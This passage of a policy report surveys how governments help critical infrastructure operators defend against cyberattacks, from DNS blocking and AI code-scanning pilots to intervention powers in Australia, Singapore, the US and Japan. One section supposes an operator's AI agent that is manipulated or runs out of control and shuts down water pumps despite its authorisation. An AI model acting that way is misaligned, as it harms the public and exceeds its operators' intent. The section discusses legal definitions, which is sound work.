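
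The NCSC has made exceptions. In 2021 about 1,000 companies in the health service's supply chain were using protective DNS, according to Vumetric's *You wanna use GCHQ offshoot NCSC's threat intel feeds?* (2021). Ian Levy, then the agency's technical chief, explained why it would not go further: "You probably don't want the country's DNS being run by GCHQ!" Lookups reveal which sites people visit, so a national service would give an intelligence agency a sensitive record of people's private lives. The NCSC instead advises companies to buy protective DNS from a commercial provider, according to *The U.K.’s NCSC Recommends Protective DNS for Government and Industry* by Infoblox, which sells such a service.

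Since May 2024 the NCSC has had a way around the problem, a service called Share and Defend. It gives internet providers such as BT its data on malicious sites, which they add to their own filters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. The agency does not see the lookups. Computer Weekly reports that each provider decides which sites to block based on its own assessment of the risk. A small water company may benefit without applying for anything, provided its internet provider takes part and its computers use the provider's resolver.

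France can compel providers to do this. Under a law of August 2023, its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, can act against a domain whose use threatens national security. If attackers have hijacked an innocent owner's domain, ANSSI first gives the owner time to fix the problem. If attackers registered the domain themselves, ANSSI can immediately tell DNS providers, which include the big telecoms carriers, to block it or redirect its traffic to a server that ANSSI controls. Redirection helps investigators find infected computers, because those computers keep trying to contact the attackers. The telecoms regulator supervises the use of this power and must approve extending a redirection beyond two months.

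A French carrier must obey such an order, while a British one can ignore an entry on the NCSC's list. But the French power covers only threats to national security, so it wouldn't cover most of the ordinary fraud that Share and Defend is designed to stop. The voluntary list would probably be quicker during a surge, because the NCSC can add a thousand domains without writing an order for each.

### Scanning from outside, monitoring from inside

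CISA offers American operators, including private ones, a free scan of everything they have connected to the internet. The scan checks from outside the network, as an attacker would, for outdated software and systems that should not be exposed. Operators get a weekly report and a quicker warning if a finding is urgent. Nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations had enrolled by August 2024. CISA says participants typically reduce their exposure by 40 percent within a year, but organisations that ask for a scan are probably more willing than others to act on the results.

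CISA's CyberSentry programme looks for intruders already inside a network, whom a scan for exposed weaknesses would miss. It places sensors in the networks of selected operators, including those that run operational technology, and analysts compare the traffic with what the government knows about foreign hackers, some of it secret. Operators join by agreement. In July 2025 a manager at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Congress that the laboratory's staff had stopped examining the sensor data because their funding had run out. CISA said that the programme was still operating. Operators might reasonably assume that their networks are being monitored as closely as before, even though fewer people are examining the data.

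Japan helps operators detect threats themselves. On 31 July 2026 the government adopted a basic policy on early detection, after investigators had found malicious software hidden for long periods in the control systems at the core of some networks. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection* (2026), officials will run mock attacks to train staff in energy, transport, logistics, communications and finance, and will share detection methods with allied countries. Common guidelines on measures such as access limits and backups apply from October. The policy suits companies large enough to have staff to train, as Japan's roughly 250 designated operators generally are.

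| Service | What it does | Can private operators use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS (UK) | Refuses lookups of malicious domains | Generally no |
| Share and Defend (UK) | Gives internet providers a list of sites to block | Yes, through a participating provider |
| External scanning (US) | Checks internet-facing systems for flaws | Yes, on request |
| CyberSentry (US) | Monitors traffic inside the network | Selected operators, by agreement |
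| Domain orders (France) | Make DNS providers block or redirect a domain | Yes, through their provider |
| Detection support (Japan) | Trains staff and shares detection methods | Yes, in five named fields |

### AI tools for public bodies

In 2026 the UK government began to use AI models to search its own software for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot, in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used the latest models to scan code the government had already published. They produced 407 findings at a cost of £13,000 for model use, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were flaws that other safeguards already covered. The teams fixed every critical finding and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of them.

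One critical flaw was in the automation behind an important digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change, and the system would run them. An attacker might then have stolen the system's access tokens and altered the service's code.

One team used a chain of six AI agents, each challenging the work of the one before, and a person checked the final results. Another ran conventional scanning tools first and gave their output to the model as leads. The centre concluded that a well-designed process mattered more than the choice of model, which fits Epoch AI's suspicion that money and effort explain part of the rise in discoveries. The centre also found that agents suggested flaws much faster than people could check them, and that departments still had to fit each patch into their normal work. The £13,000 excludes staff time, which probably cost more.

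Two pilot projects had found and addressed more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities by October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and ministers promised to extend the programme. The extension covers government systems, not private operators. The method would not transfer easily to water companies, because they buy most of their software and cannot see the code.

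A water company does control how it sets up the software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a closer model, a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used AI to look for configuration mistakes in their own cloud systems. A tool that did the same for firewalls and remote-access accounts might have warned the Polish wind and solar farms that their firewalls allowed logins without a second proof of identity.

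In August 2026 California's governor announced an AI cyber defence programme meant to help state agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure providers detect and respond to attacks, according to Law360's *Calif. Unveils Novel AI Cyber Defense Plan For Critical Assets*. It is the only one of these government AI programmes that includes infrastructure operators from the start, but it is too new to have a track record.

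The UK also wants to automate more of the response, and NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) presents a national programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. The agency's Dave Chismon does not think autonomous defence is ready to rely on, so the programme looks like an investment for later years rather than protection against current attacks.

### Project Glasswing, where a company chose the recipients

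The largest transfer of AI capability to defenders in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which alone decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws. These included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026). No statute governed the choice, and organisations that Anthropic left out had nowhere to appeal.

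Choosing large software companies was easy to defend. Their products run almost everywhere, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small utility's office computers get the fix once the utility updates them. A government selection process would also have taken months, at a time when other developers were close to similar capabilities.

However, Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in May that early access had not included any makers of industrial control systems. The equipment most likely to cause physical harm therefore missed the head start. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, Corman (2026) did not blame Anthropic in particular, because in his view most security work favours office technology and the largest companies. He also pointed out that control equipment often contains open-source components that nobody has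 listed. Glasswing's partners might fix a flaw in such a component without the maker of a pump controller ever learning that its product needs the update.

To fill the gap, a state could have asked Anthropic to add the main makers of controllers, as IAPS recommended, or bought access for them. The British pilot suggests that a month of scanning costs less than one engineer's annual salary. But a small equipment maker would still need people to check the findings, write the patches and test them on real pumps, which is probably a bigger obstacle than access to a model.

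### How many people there are

Dismissals, buyouts and resignations reduced CISA's staff from about 3,400 in January 2025 to about 2,400 a year later, a loss of nearly 30 percent. The number of reported flaws then doubled in 2026. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, David Hinchman (2026) of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the administration's budget request for 2027 would cut spending on infrastructure assessments by about 42 percent from the 2026 level. It would also cut the budget for working with operators and other outside partners by about 65 percent. He warned that such reductions could limit the help that water systems get with assessments and planning.

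The scanners can keep running with fewer staff, but advice is harder to provide, because a utility that receives a report full of unfamiliar terms may need somebody to explain which item to fix first. There seems to be no published count of the CERT/CC analysts who handle vulnerability reports, so outsiders cannot test Katie Moussouris's worry that reports will have to wait.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, consists of private security companies contracted in advance to help with serious incidents. National authorities, not operators, request its help, and ENISA runs it with €36 million over three years. If a day of an expert's time costs €2,000, that would buy 6,000 days a year, or about 27 people working full-time, roughly one for each member state. The money could pay for a strong response to one or two serious incidents at once. The EU can convert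 unused services into preparatory work, such as testing hospitals for weaknesses.

Estonia relies on volunteers. After a wave of cyberattacks on its government, banks and media in 2007, specialists formed a cyber unit within the Defence League, the country's volunteer defence force. The unit's members, probably a few hundred, work in banks, telecoms and public bodies and train together in their spare time. The state gets skills it could not afford to employ full-time, from people who already know one another when a crisis begins.

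The US National Guard, whose part-time soldiers normally serve under state governors, had nearly 4,000 people in 59 cyber units in 2019. When a cyberattack severely disrupted the city of St. Paul in July 2025, Minnesota's governor sent in the Guard's cyber specialists.

| Source of people | Size | Who can call on them |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | About 2,400, down from 3,400 | Federal agencies, and operators on request |
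| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | €36 million over three years | National authorities and EU bodies |
| Estonia's cyber volunteers | Probably a few hundred | Estonian authorities |
| US National Guard | Nearly 4,000 in cyber units (2019) | State governors, or the President |

These pools overlap with the staff of the organisations they are supposed to help. A volunteer who defends an Estonian bank on weekdays can't also defend the power company if both come under attack, and many American guardsmen with cyber skills have civilian jobs in security. Reserves therefore help most when an attack hits one place. The EU contracts have a similar weakness, because the contractors' private customers will need help at the same time, although an advance contract should put the EU near the front of the queue.

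### Small water utilities

Some American water utilities lack protective services from the state. In the last week of July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,800 people, the attack affected a pump at the treatment plant. Public works staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to Noyes (2026), in *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*. The staff already had a working backup and knew how to use it, which no outside agency could have arranged on the day of the attack.

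Many water utilities are less well prepared. The United States has about 53,000 community water systems, which serve the same people all year. Some 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. These small systems usually have no security specialist, and 57 percent of water operators expect to retire within ten years, according to Corman. The same small budget must cover both clean-water rules and security, and old control equipment may not support modern protection. Small systems also fall outside the federal duty to assess cyber risks, so most of their protection depends on help they ask for.

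Help that utilities must ask for tends to reach those that need it less, even when it is free. The threat-sharing body WaterISAC has only about 420 community water systems as members, or 0.8 percent of the total. Small utilities find its dues too expensive, according to FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026). The Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit, designed a free training pilot for small and medium-sized water utilities, but roughly equal numbers of small, medium and large ones took part, according to its *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. At a very small utility, the person who handles such invitations may also have to repair pipes.

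The US Department of Agriculture's "circuit riders" are technicians who travel between rural water systems and help with operations and paperwork. A year-long pilot that ended in 2025 added cybersecurity to their work, and they carried out 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts. FDD reports that utilities were most willing to take part when somebody came in person and used plain language. The House and Senate versions of the Farm Bill would both create dedicated cyber riders. If each rider visited one utility a week, or about 50 a year, annual visits to all 45,000 small systems would take some 900 riders. Visits every three years would take 300, which is expensive but imaginable.

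#### Free services from volunteers and companies

DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, spent two years matching nearly 450 experts with water utilities in seven states. In August 2026 it and the National Rural Water Association launched the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to monitor rural utilities for intrusions and advise them. By late November it was doing so in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The centre can reach far more places than the volunteers could, and the association already knows the people who run the water systems. But it is a private initiative and can continue only while it has funding.

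The federal government's own programme, Project Watershed 250, began on 31 August as a six-month pilot in Texas. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google, the industrial security specialist Dragos and the firewall maker Fortinet, provide free services to water utilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, runs the pilot, with CISA and the EPA as federal partners. Like Glasswing, it depends on what companies choose to give. They may have commercial reasons to offer free services for six months, since a utility that builds its defences around a free product may feel obliged to pay for it later.

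In May, Nicole Tisdale, a former White House National Security Council official, recommended a public alternative in which the EPA would build AI tools for small utilities, alongside cyber circuit riders (Tisdale, 2026). The tools would need the circuit riders' support, because a list of 40 weaknesses is of little use without somebody to explain which three matter. Corman's cheapest suggestion is that a utility should not have a connection it cannot afford to protect. After the summer attacks, federal agencies also advised utilities to take control equipment off the internet where they could. Disconnecting can make operations harder, though, since one operator may use remote access to look after wells many miles apart.

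#### A plan that divides utilities by size

Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky propose a five-part federal plan in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, 5 October 2026). It combines stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones, and federal support to make both possible. They consider the Texas pilot well intentioned but say it does not address the underlying technical, legal and practical causes.

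About 80 percent of US water systems lack basic security. Even the roughly 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems, which serve most of the population, have not adopted the advanced defences common in aviation, finance and nuclear power. The EPA has no clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity requirements, and small systems lack the money, staff and expertise to defend themselves, whatever the law requires.

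Dividing utilities by size makes sense because fewer than 5,000 systems serve most Americans, which is few enough to inspect. It would also avoid repeating the EPA's failed 2023 memorandum, which small utilities said they lacked the means to follow. But Congress would have to impose any stronger duties on large systems, and the water industry and some lawmakers disagree about who should write them. The proposed Water Cyber Shield Act would have the EPA set tiered standards and would provide $600 million a year. Industry groups would rather have their own organisation write standards, much as the electricity industry does, mainly for systems that serve at least 3,300 people.

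The proposed $600 million would come to about $11,000 a year for each community water system if the government divided it evenly. That would not pay for a part-time specialist, so the money would help more if spent on circuit riders and shared monitoring than on grants to individual utilities. Small systems would also need that help every year, because attackers will keep finding new flaws in equipment that a town of 1,800 people cannot afford to replace.

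## Government action inside an operator's systems

Circuit riders, reservists and volunteers can help only an operator that lets them in. If attackers take control of a city's water pumps and the company that runs them refuses help or cannot organise a response, the government must decide whether to send its own staff into the network without the company's consent. Australia has a detailed law on such intervention. Singapore's minister has a broader power, but when intruders entered four telecoms companies there, government agencies worked alongside the companies. The United States has no general power to enter operators' networks, though its courts have let the FBI delete malicious software from private machines.

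### What counts as a serious incident in Australia

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has applied since December 2021. The current version, which the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) publishes, lets the home affairs minister act only if four conditions hold:

- An incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
- It has affected a critical infrastructure asset, or is likely to.
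- There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
- No existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, the minister does not also have to show the risk of serious harm. The minister cannot delegate the decision.

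These conditions require an actual or imminent incident, so the minister could not use Part 3A to work through a backlog of missing patches. An unpatched firewall does not qualify unless somebody has attacked it or is about to. A quiet, months-long intrusion into a power company's systems could qualify, since the incident has already occurred and the act counts a loss of confidentiality as an effect on the asset.

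### Information, orders and entry

Once the conditions are met, the minister can authorise the Secretary, who heads the Department of Home Affairs, to use any of three tools.

- An information direction makes an operator hand over what it knows about the incident. The minister only has to believe that such directions would help the response.
- An action direction orders an operator that is unwilling or unable to respond properly to do something or to stop doing it. The order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible, and disobeying it is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.
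- An intervention request asks the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency, to act on the operator's systems itself.

Parliament originally wrote all three tools for cyberattacks. Since 20 December 2024, the government can also use the two kinds of direction in other serious incidents, such as floods or sabotage. It can still request an intervention only for a cyber security incident.

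For the water company, the Secretary would apply to the minister for permission to send in ASD. The minister would have to conclude that ordering the company to act would not work, perhaps because it has nobody capable of carrying out the order. The tests for an action direction would also apply. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister would then have to agree. They can do so orally if they put it in writing within 48 hours.

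Next the minister must send the company a draft of the authorisation and give it 24 hours to respond, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. The authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The minister can issue another when it expires, but must consider how many there have already been. The Secretary's request to ASD must match the authorised text exactly, so officials can't add tasks once the ministers have agreed.

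### What the intelligence agency may do inside

Once the request is in force, the act allows ASD's staff to access and modify the company's computers, install software to analyse them, and copy, restore, change or delete data and programs. They may also change how a computer works, connect or disconnect machines, and take computers away. These powers cover nearly everything a private incident response team would do.

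ASD's staff can require the company to give them information, help and access to its buildings, though not to homes. If the company refuses them entry, they may go in anyway, and the act allows police officers to use reasonable force against property, such as a locked door, but not against people.

The minister cannot authorise a request that would involve ASD taking offensive action against the attackers. ASD staff also may not intercept communications or read stored messages where Australia's telecommunications laws forbid it. ASD must remove any equipment it added and return any it took as soon as the equipment is no longer needed for the response, or when the request ends.

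Within 48 hours of giving the authorisation, the minister must send a copy to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the watchdog for the intelligence agencies. ASD must tell the two ministers what it did and how well it worked within three months after the request ends. The Secretary must also report on the incident to the parliamentary committee on intelligence.

The act also allows a milder form of government presence in a network. If the operator of a system of national significance cannot produce the technical reports the government wants, the Secretary can issue a notice requiring it to install a program that sends system information, but no personal information, to ASD. Each notice lasts up to 12 months. In July 2026 the government proposed repealing this arrangement.

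#### When the culprit is an AI agent

ASD can intervene only in a "cyber security incident", which the act defines as unauthorised access to computers or data, or unauthorised changes or interference. AI agents make the word "unauthorised" harder to apply. *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a Department of Home Affairs consultation paper, accepts that the definition may be unclear when an AI tool carries out an attack that nobody can trace to a person, or when an operator's own AI system does the damage after somebody manipulates it or it runs out of control.

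The second situation is harder for the law to handle. If a water company has authorised an AI agent to adjust its pumps and the agent starts shutting them down, the agent arguably had permission to access every system it used. A minister who wanted to send in ASD could face a legal dispute during the emergency. The department proposed to include serious cases like this in the definition while excluding ordinary software bugs, routine outages and model errors. It accepted comments until the end of July 2026.

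### Has Australia ever used the power?

No Australian minister is publicly known to have ever authorised an intervention. The government could not easily keep one secret for long, because the Secretary's annual report to Parliament must include any authorisations under Part 3A. An intervention in the past few months might not have appeared in a report yet.

The Australian government has prepared to use its power to intervene in operators' networks. iTnews' *Dept Home Affairs continues building out the SOCI Act* quotes Anstee, a department official, describing a government capability to "step onto critical networks in the most extreme scenarios". But after thieves took the personal data of millions of customers from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in late 2022, the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, called the law "bloody useless" in such a crisis. The law was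 about keeping essential services running, so it did not fit the theft of customer records well.

The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) reported that the act's users find it too reactive and too slow for the risks it is meant to address. The review recommended looking at earlier intervention powers, and the government accepted all the recommendations in principle. The first changes the government has put out for consultation concern ministerial orders rather than entry by the Australian Signals Directorate.

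### What companies objected to

In late 2020 the Department of Home Affairs published a draft bill that offered what its *Exposure Draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 Explanatory Document* called "government assistance" after significant cyberattacks. Large technology companies saw the assistance as a threat. Microsoft argued that a company's own responders would have to stop work to brief officials who did not know its systems, and that these officials would add to the "fog of war". Amazon's cloud business asked what would trigger the powers, how the government would know that its help was improving matters, and whether a company could appeal.

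In June 2021 ASD's head, Rachel Noble, told the parliamentary committee about an attack on a well-known company that ASD had learned of from the media. Five days later the company had still not supplied basic information about its network. After two weeks the network was still down and ASD could offer only general advice, and three months later attackers infected the company again. The case shows that an operator's reluctance to cooperate can do harm, but ASD mainly lacked information, so it supports the information direction better than entry into an operator's systems.

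The committee recommended splitting the bill so that Parliament could pass the emergency powers quickly, according to iTnews' *Cyber incident takeover powers reintroduced to parliament*. Karen Andrews, then home affairs minister, said the powers would bring responses to cyber threats closer to those for physical ones. In the Senate, the Greens proposed an amendment noting the lack of support from logistics, technology and education groups, but it failed. iTnews' *Gov says 'community' expected it to have cyber incident intervention powers* quotes government senator Davey's reply, in which Davey repeatedly called the powers a last resort and pointed out that the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister had to agree.

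Parliament passed the powers in late 2021. A second act in April 2022 added most of the other duties and extended legal protection to contractors that help a company comply, but kept the power of entry. Companies did not get the right of appeal they wanted. Parliament also excluded decisions made under the powers from the main statute for challenging government decisions in court, as the law firm Lander & Rogers noted.

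The argument resumed in 2024, when the government widened the directions to cover all hazards. According to the Australian Parliament's *Evidence to the Committee*, the Australian Institute of Company Directors called the framing of the powers "largely unfettered". The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, feared that the government would make companies unaffected by an attack change their defences because of another company's failings. The department answered that the powers remained a last resort, available only if no other regulatory system could cope and the company was unwilling or unable to respond. This is true of orders and entry, but the minister can authorise information directions without showing that the company has failed.

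The government has a fairly good case for its power to enter operators' systems. The conditions are strict, three ministers must agree, and five years have passed without a known intervention, so the fear that officials would use the power casually has not come true. Microsoft's point about unfamiliar systems is harder to answer, because requiring ministers' approval makes interventions rarer but doesn't help ASD's staff understand a particular company's network.

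### Singapore: a broad power and a joint operation

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 gives officials powers that grow with the seriousness of the incident. In a serious incident, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can have officers enter premises, inspect and scan affected computers, and order people to take remedial measures such as removing malicious software or installing updates.

The emergency power goes further, letting the minister sign a certificate that authorises or directs any person or organisation to take whatever measures are needed to prevent, detect or counter a threat to computers. The minister must be satisfied that this is necessary against a serious and imminent threat to an essential service, or to interests such as national security, public health or the economy. Anyone who obstructs the measures can go to prison for up to ten years. The act does not require a second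 minister's agreement or give the owner 24 hours to comment and, unlike Australia's, it does not list permitted technical acts.

Singapore's largest test came from UNC3886, a spying group that Google's Mandiant has linked to China, which targeted all four of the country's main telecoms companies, M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) describes one case in which the intruders used a zero-day to get past a firewall and took a small amount of technical data, probably about the network itself. It also describes a case in which they used rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's presence, so defenders had to check whole networks.

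The companies themselves noticed the intruders and told the Cyber Security Agency and the telecoms regulator. According to The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886* (2026), the joint response, Operation Cyber Guardian, began in March 2025. It had lasted more than eleven months when the government described it in February 2026. More than 100 defenders from six government agencies took part, including the military's digital service and the Internal Security Department. *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* mentions a specialist from the regulator and a military officer who led teams that studied the affected networks and hunted for intruders inside them.

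The defenders closed the intruders' entry points and increased monitoring. The agency found no evidence that the group had disrupted services or reached customers' records, but the group did gain limited access to critical systems in one instance. The lack of evidence about customer records is less reassuring because the agency was describing its own operation and the intruders had used tools made to leave few traces. The government expects the group to try again.

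The official account describes a partnership and does not mention the emergency power. The government had little reason to compel the companies, because they had reported the intrusion and wanted help. Knowing that the government could compel them may still have encouraged them to cooperate, and cooperation is easier to arrange in a small country with four large telecoms companies and one regulator than in most others. Even so, Singapore carried out its largest response through cooperation, with more than 100 officials working on private networks for most of a year.

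Australia's law limits each authorisation to 20 days, so an eleven-month intervention would take 17 in a row. The drafters seem to have had in mind a short emergency in which ASD stops the damage and leaves. Removing a patient spy takes much longer and would be hard without the owner's cooperation.

### The American route: a warrant to delete malicious software

No American agency has a general power to enter an operator's network to defend it. CISA's teams come when an operator asks. The FBI, however, can ask a judge for a warrant to search computers for evidence of a crime, and since 2021 it has used such warrants to remove malicious software from machines whose owners may not have known about the infection.

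The warrants rest on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Judges could normally authorise searches only in their own district, which was impractical when one attack had infected computers in dozens of districts. An amendment in effect since December 2016 lets one judge authorise remote access to machines in many districts, if criminals have damaged computers in at least five of them or have used technology to hide where a machine is. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, which they can do electronically, and the judge can let them wait until the operation is over.

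#### Exchange servers, 2021

In early 2021 a hacking group that Microsoft called Hafnium, and linked to China, exploited zero-day flaws in Exchange Server, which many organisations use to run their own email. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, and other groups soon began exploiting the same flaws. Attackers often left a web shell, a small script that lets them send commands to a server over the internet. Installing the patch fixed the flaws but did not remove the shell, so attackers could still have access to a patched server.

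Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds remained on American servers weeks later. On 9 April a federal judge in Texas gave the FBI 14 days to act. Agents used the attackers' password to access each shell, copied it as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete only that file. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April.

The FBI removed only the web shells of one early group. It did not install Microsoft's patches or look for other malicious software the attackers might have left. If an owner did nothing afterwards, the server was still vulnerable, and another intruder might have had access to it.

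#### Routers used by Volt Typhoon, 2024

The router operation acted on equipment the attackers were using more than on their targets' systems. Volt Typhoon, the group behind the Littleton break-in, hid its traffic by sending it through routers in American homes and small offices. Most were Cisco and Netgear models so old that their makers no longer issued patches. A judge approved the operation in December 2023, and the Justice Department disclosed it on 31 January 2024.

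The FBI deleted the malicious software and changed settings on each router to block contact with the machines that controlled it. The FBI had first tested the commands on the same router models, and it reported that they did not affect the routers' normal functions. Restarting a router undid the new settings and left it open to reinfection. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding its network of hijacked routers.

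| | Exchange servers | Volt Typhoon's routers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | April 2021 | January 2024 |
| Machines | Hundreds of email servers in the US | Hundreds of small routers in the US |
| What the FBI changed | Deleted one group's web shells | Deleted malicious software and blocked contact with its controllers |
| What it left | Unpatched flaws and any other malicious software | Old routers that can no longer be patched |
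| How it told owners | Email from an FBI address, or through their internet providers | Direct notice, or through their internet providers |

Owners in both cases learned about the FBI's action afterwards, and people do not always believe messages from the FBI. Littleton's manager thought a real call from the bureau was a scam. An email saying the FBI had already been inside their server would probably make many people more suspicious, and an owner who deletes the email will not install the patch.

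Officials liked the operations because they were quick and seem to have broken nothing. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed another piece of spying software, PlugX, from more than 4,200 American computers. But Rule 41 is a poor substitute for a power to protect infrastructure. A warrant requires a crime, and a warrant for mass removal usually requires computers that criminals have already damaged, so the FBI could not use one to patch a utility's firewall before an attack. The rule also refers to searching for electronic information and seizing or copying it. Deleting a criminal's file after copying it fits that wording better than installing a vendor's patch, which may be one reason the FBI did not fix the Exchange flaws.

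The FBI's method works best when many machines have the same infection, because agents can test one command and send it to all of them. A water company's network is unique, so agents could not rehearse on an identical one.

### Why unfamiliar machinery is dangerous to touch

Operators of physical plant have the most reason to fear outsiders in their systems. An unexpected request that an office computer would usually survive may make an old industrial controller stop or behave unpredictably, because its designers assumed that only a few known machines would ever contact it.

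NIST's guide to securing operational technology describes some well-known accidents during network scans and tests. In one, a simple sweep to see which devices on a network would answer caused a robotic arm about nine feet long, then on standby, to swing 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of its reach. A similar sweep at a chip factory froze a control system and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. At a gas utility, consultants who were supposed to test the office network strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

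These stories are two decades old. Newer equipment is often sturdier, but operators keep industrial equipment for decades, so some fragile equipment is still running. People who know a plant can also disrupt it by accident. In March 2008 an engineer working as a contractor for the owner of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated a computer on the plant's business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system, and safety systems responded to the missing data as if the reactor's cooling water had fallen. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed off for about two days. A government team that has just arrived at a plant can cause the same kind of accident.

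Australian law partly addresses this danger. Before authorising an intervention, the minister must consider how it would affect the functioning of the asset and be satisfied that the work is technically feasible. The operator's engineers could best advise on both points during the 24-hour consultation, but the minister can skip it in the most urgent cases. Skipping it would be a real safety risk at a water or power company. Once ASD is inside the operator's systems, it can demand the engineers' help. That would work if the operator is willing but overwhelmed, though much less well if its engineers have left or its managers are resisting.

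The risk also varies with the task. Copying logs from an office server can hardly affect a pump. Cutting the link between the office network and the plant may stop remote control, but staff can usually run the pumps by hand for a while, as they did in Aliquippa. Changing the program on a controller can damage equipment or hurt someone. A sensible division of labour would have government staff trace and isolate the intruder while engineers from the operator or the manufacturer handle the controllers. The Australian act does not require that division, since its list of permitted acts does not distinguish between a laptop and a turbine controller.

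### Teams that the operator invites

The main alternative is a team that the operator asks for. Government specialists contribute knowledge of the attacker, some of it secret, and the operator's staff contribute knowledge of the plant. Singapore's telecoms companies and agencies worked this way, as did CISA and Littleton. In Germany, the BSI can send a mobile team in exceptional cases if the organisation under attack requests it. It sent one to Düsseldorf's university hospital after a ransomware attack in September 2020. Australian operators can also ask the government for help without ministerial authorisation.

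A team invited by the operator can still cause damage, but someone who knows the equipment is present and can object. The team can also stay as long as the work takes, without renewing a legal authorisation every few weeks.

Relying on consent also has weaknesses. A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may delay, as the one in Noble's story did, and its lawyers may spend days negotiating the terms of access while the attack continues. Or an operator may not know it needs help, as Littleton did not until the FBI called.

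Operators and governments can deal with much of this before an attack by signing an access agreement, keeping an up-to-date network diagram, naming an engineer to accompany visitors, and agreeing which systems nobody may touch without that engineer's approval. ASD's staff could also visit the most important plants in quiet times, which would make any later compulsory entry safer. The preparation takes some staff time each year, which large grid companies can spare. A utility with one technician would need somebody else to draw the diagram, and during an attack that technician would probably have to accompany the visitors while trying to restart the pumps.

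## Government action against attackers' servers

After a government team removes an intruder from one operator's network, the server the intruder used may still be running and available for attacks on other operators. Neutralisation is government action on computers outside the protected network to stop an attack launched from them. Japan has one of the most detailed public procedures for neutralisation, and its police and military have been able to use it since 1 October 2026.

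### Japan's procedure, step by step

Attackers usually send commands through a chain of routers and servers they have taken over, so the machine the victim sees tends to belong to someone who knows nothing about the attack. Of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024, 99.4 percent came from foreign addresses, according to *On the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act and Its Companion Act* (2025), a set of official slides from the National Cybersecurity Office.

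Suppose malicious commands reach a Japanese power company from a hijacked server abroad. The slides and the Cabinet Secretariat's text of the companion act lead to the following steps:

1. A police officer whom the head of the National Police Agency has picked for this work notices traffic or a program that attackers are using, or seem to be using. The officer may go further only if the need is urgent because inaction could cause serious harm to life, health or property.
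2. The Cabinet Secretariat decides whether the police or the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, should act. It follows general policy from the National Security Council.
3. The officer consults the foreign minister, who checks that the operation would stay within international law. The law requires this whenever there is no good reason to think that the server is in Japan.
4. An independent oversight commission examines the request, together with the result of that consultation, and approves it if it meets the legal conditions.
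5. Officers log in to the server remotely, find the attack program and disable it.
6. They tell whoever runs the server what they did, unless this would hamper the defence or they cannot find that person.

The police may also order the server's manager to remove the program, which makes sense for a Japanese hosting company but has little force abroad.

Only officers of Japan's National Police Agency, not the prefectural forces, may act against a server that could be in another country. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act if someone abroad has mounted a highly organised attack on the computers of government bodies, core infrastructure operators or certain defence companies. The attack must threaten lasting disruption that would gravely endanger the country, and the military's special skills or information must be indispensable. The National Public Safety Commission,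 which oversees the police, must request the order or agree to it. The order must specify the attack, the computers to protect, the measures and the period. The military then works jointly with the police.

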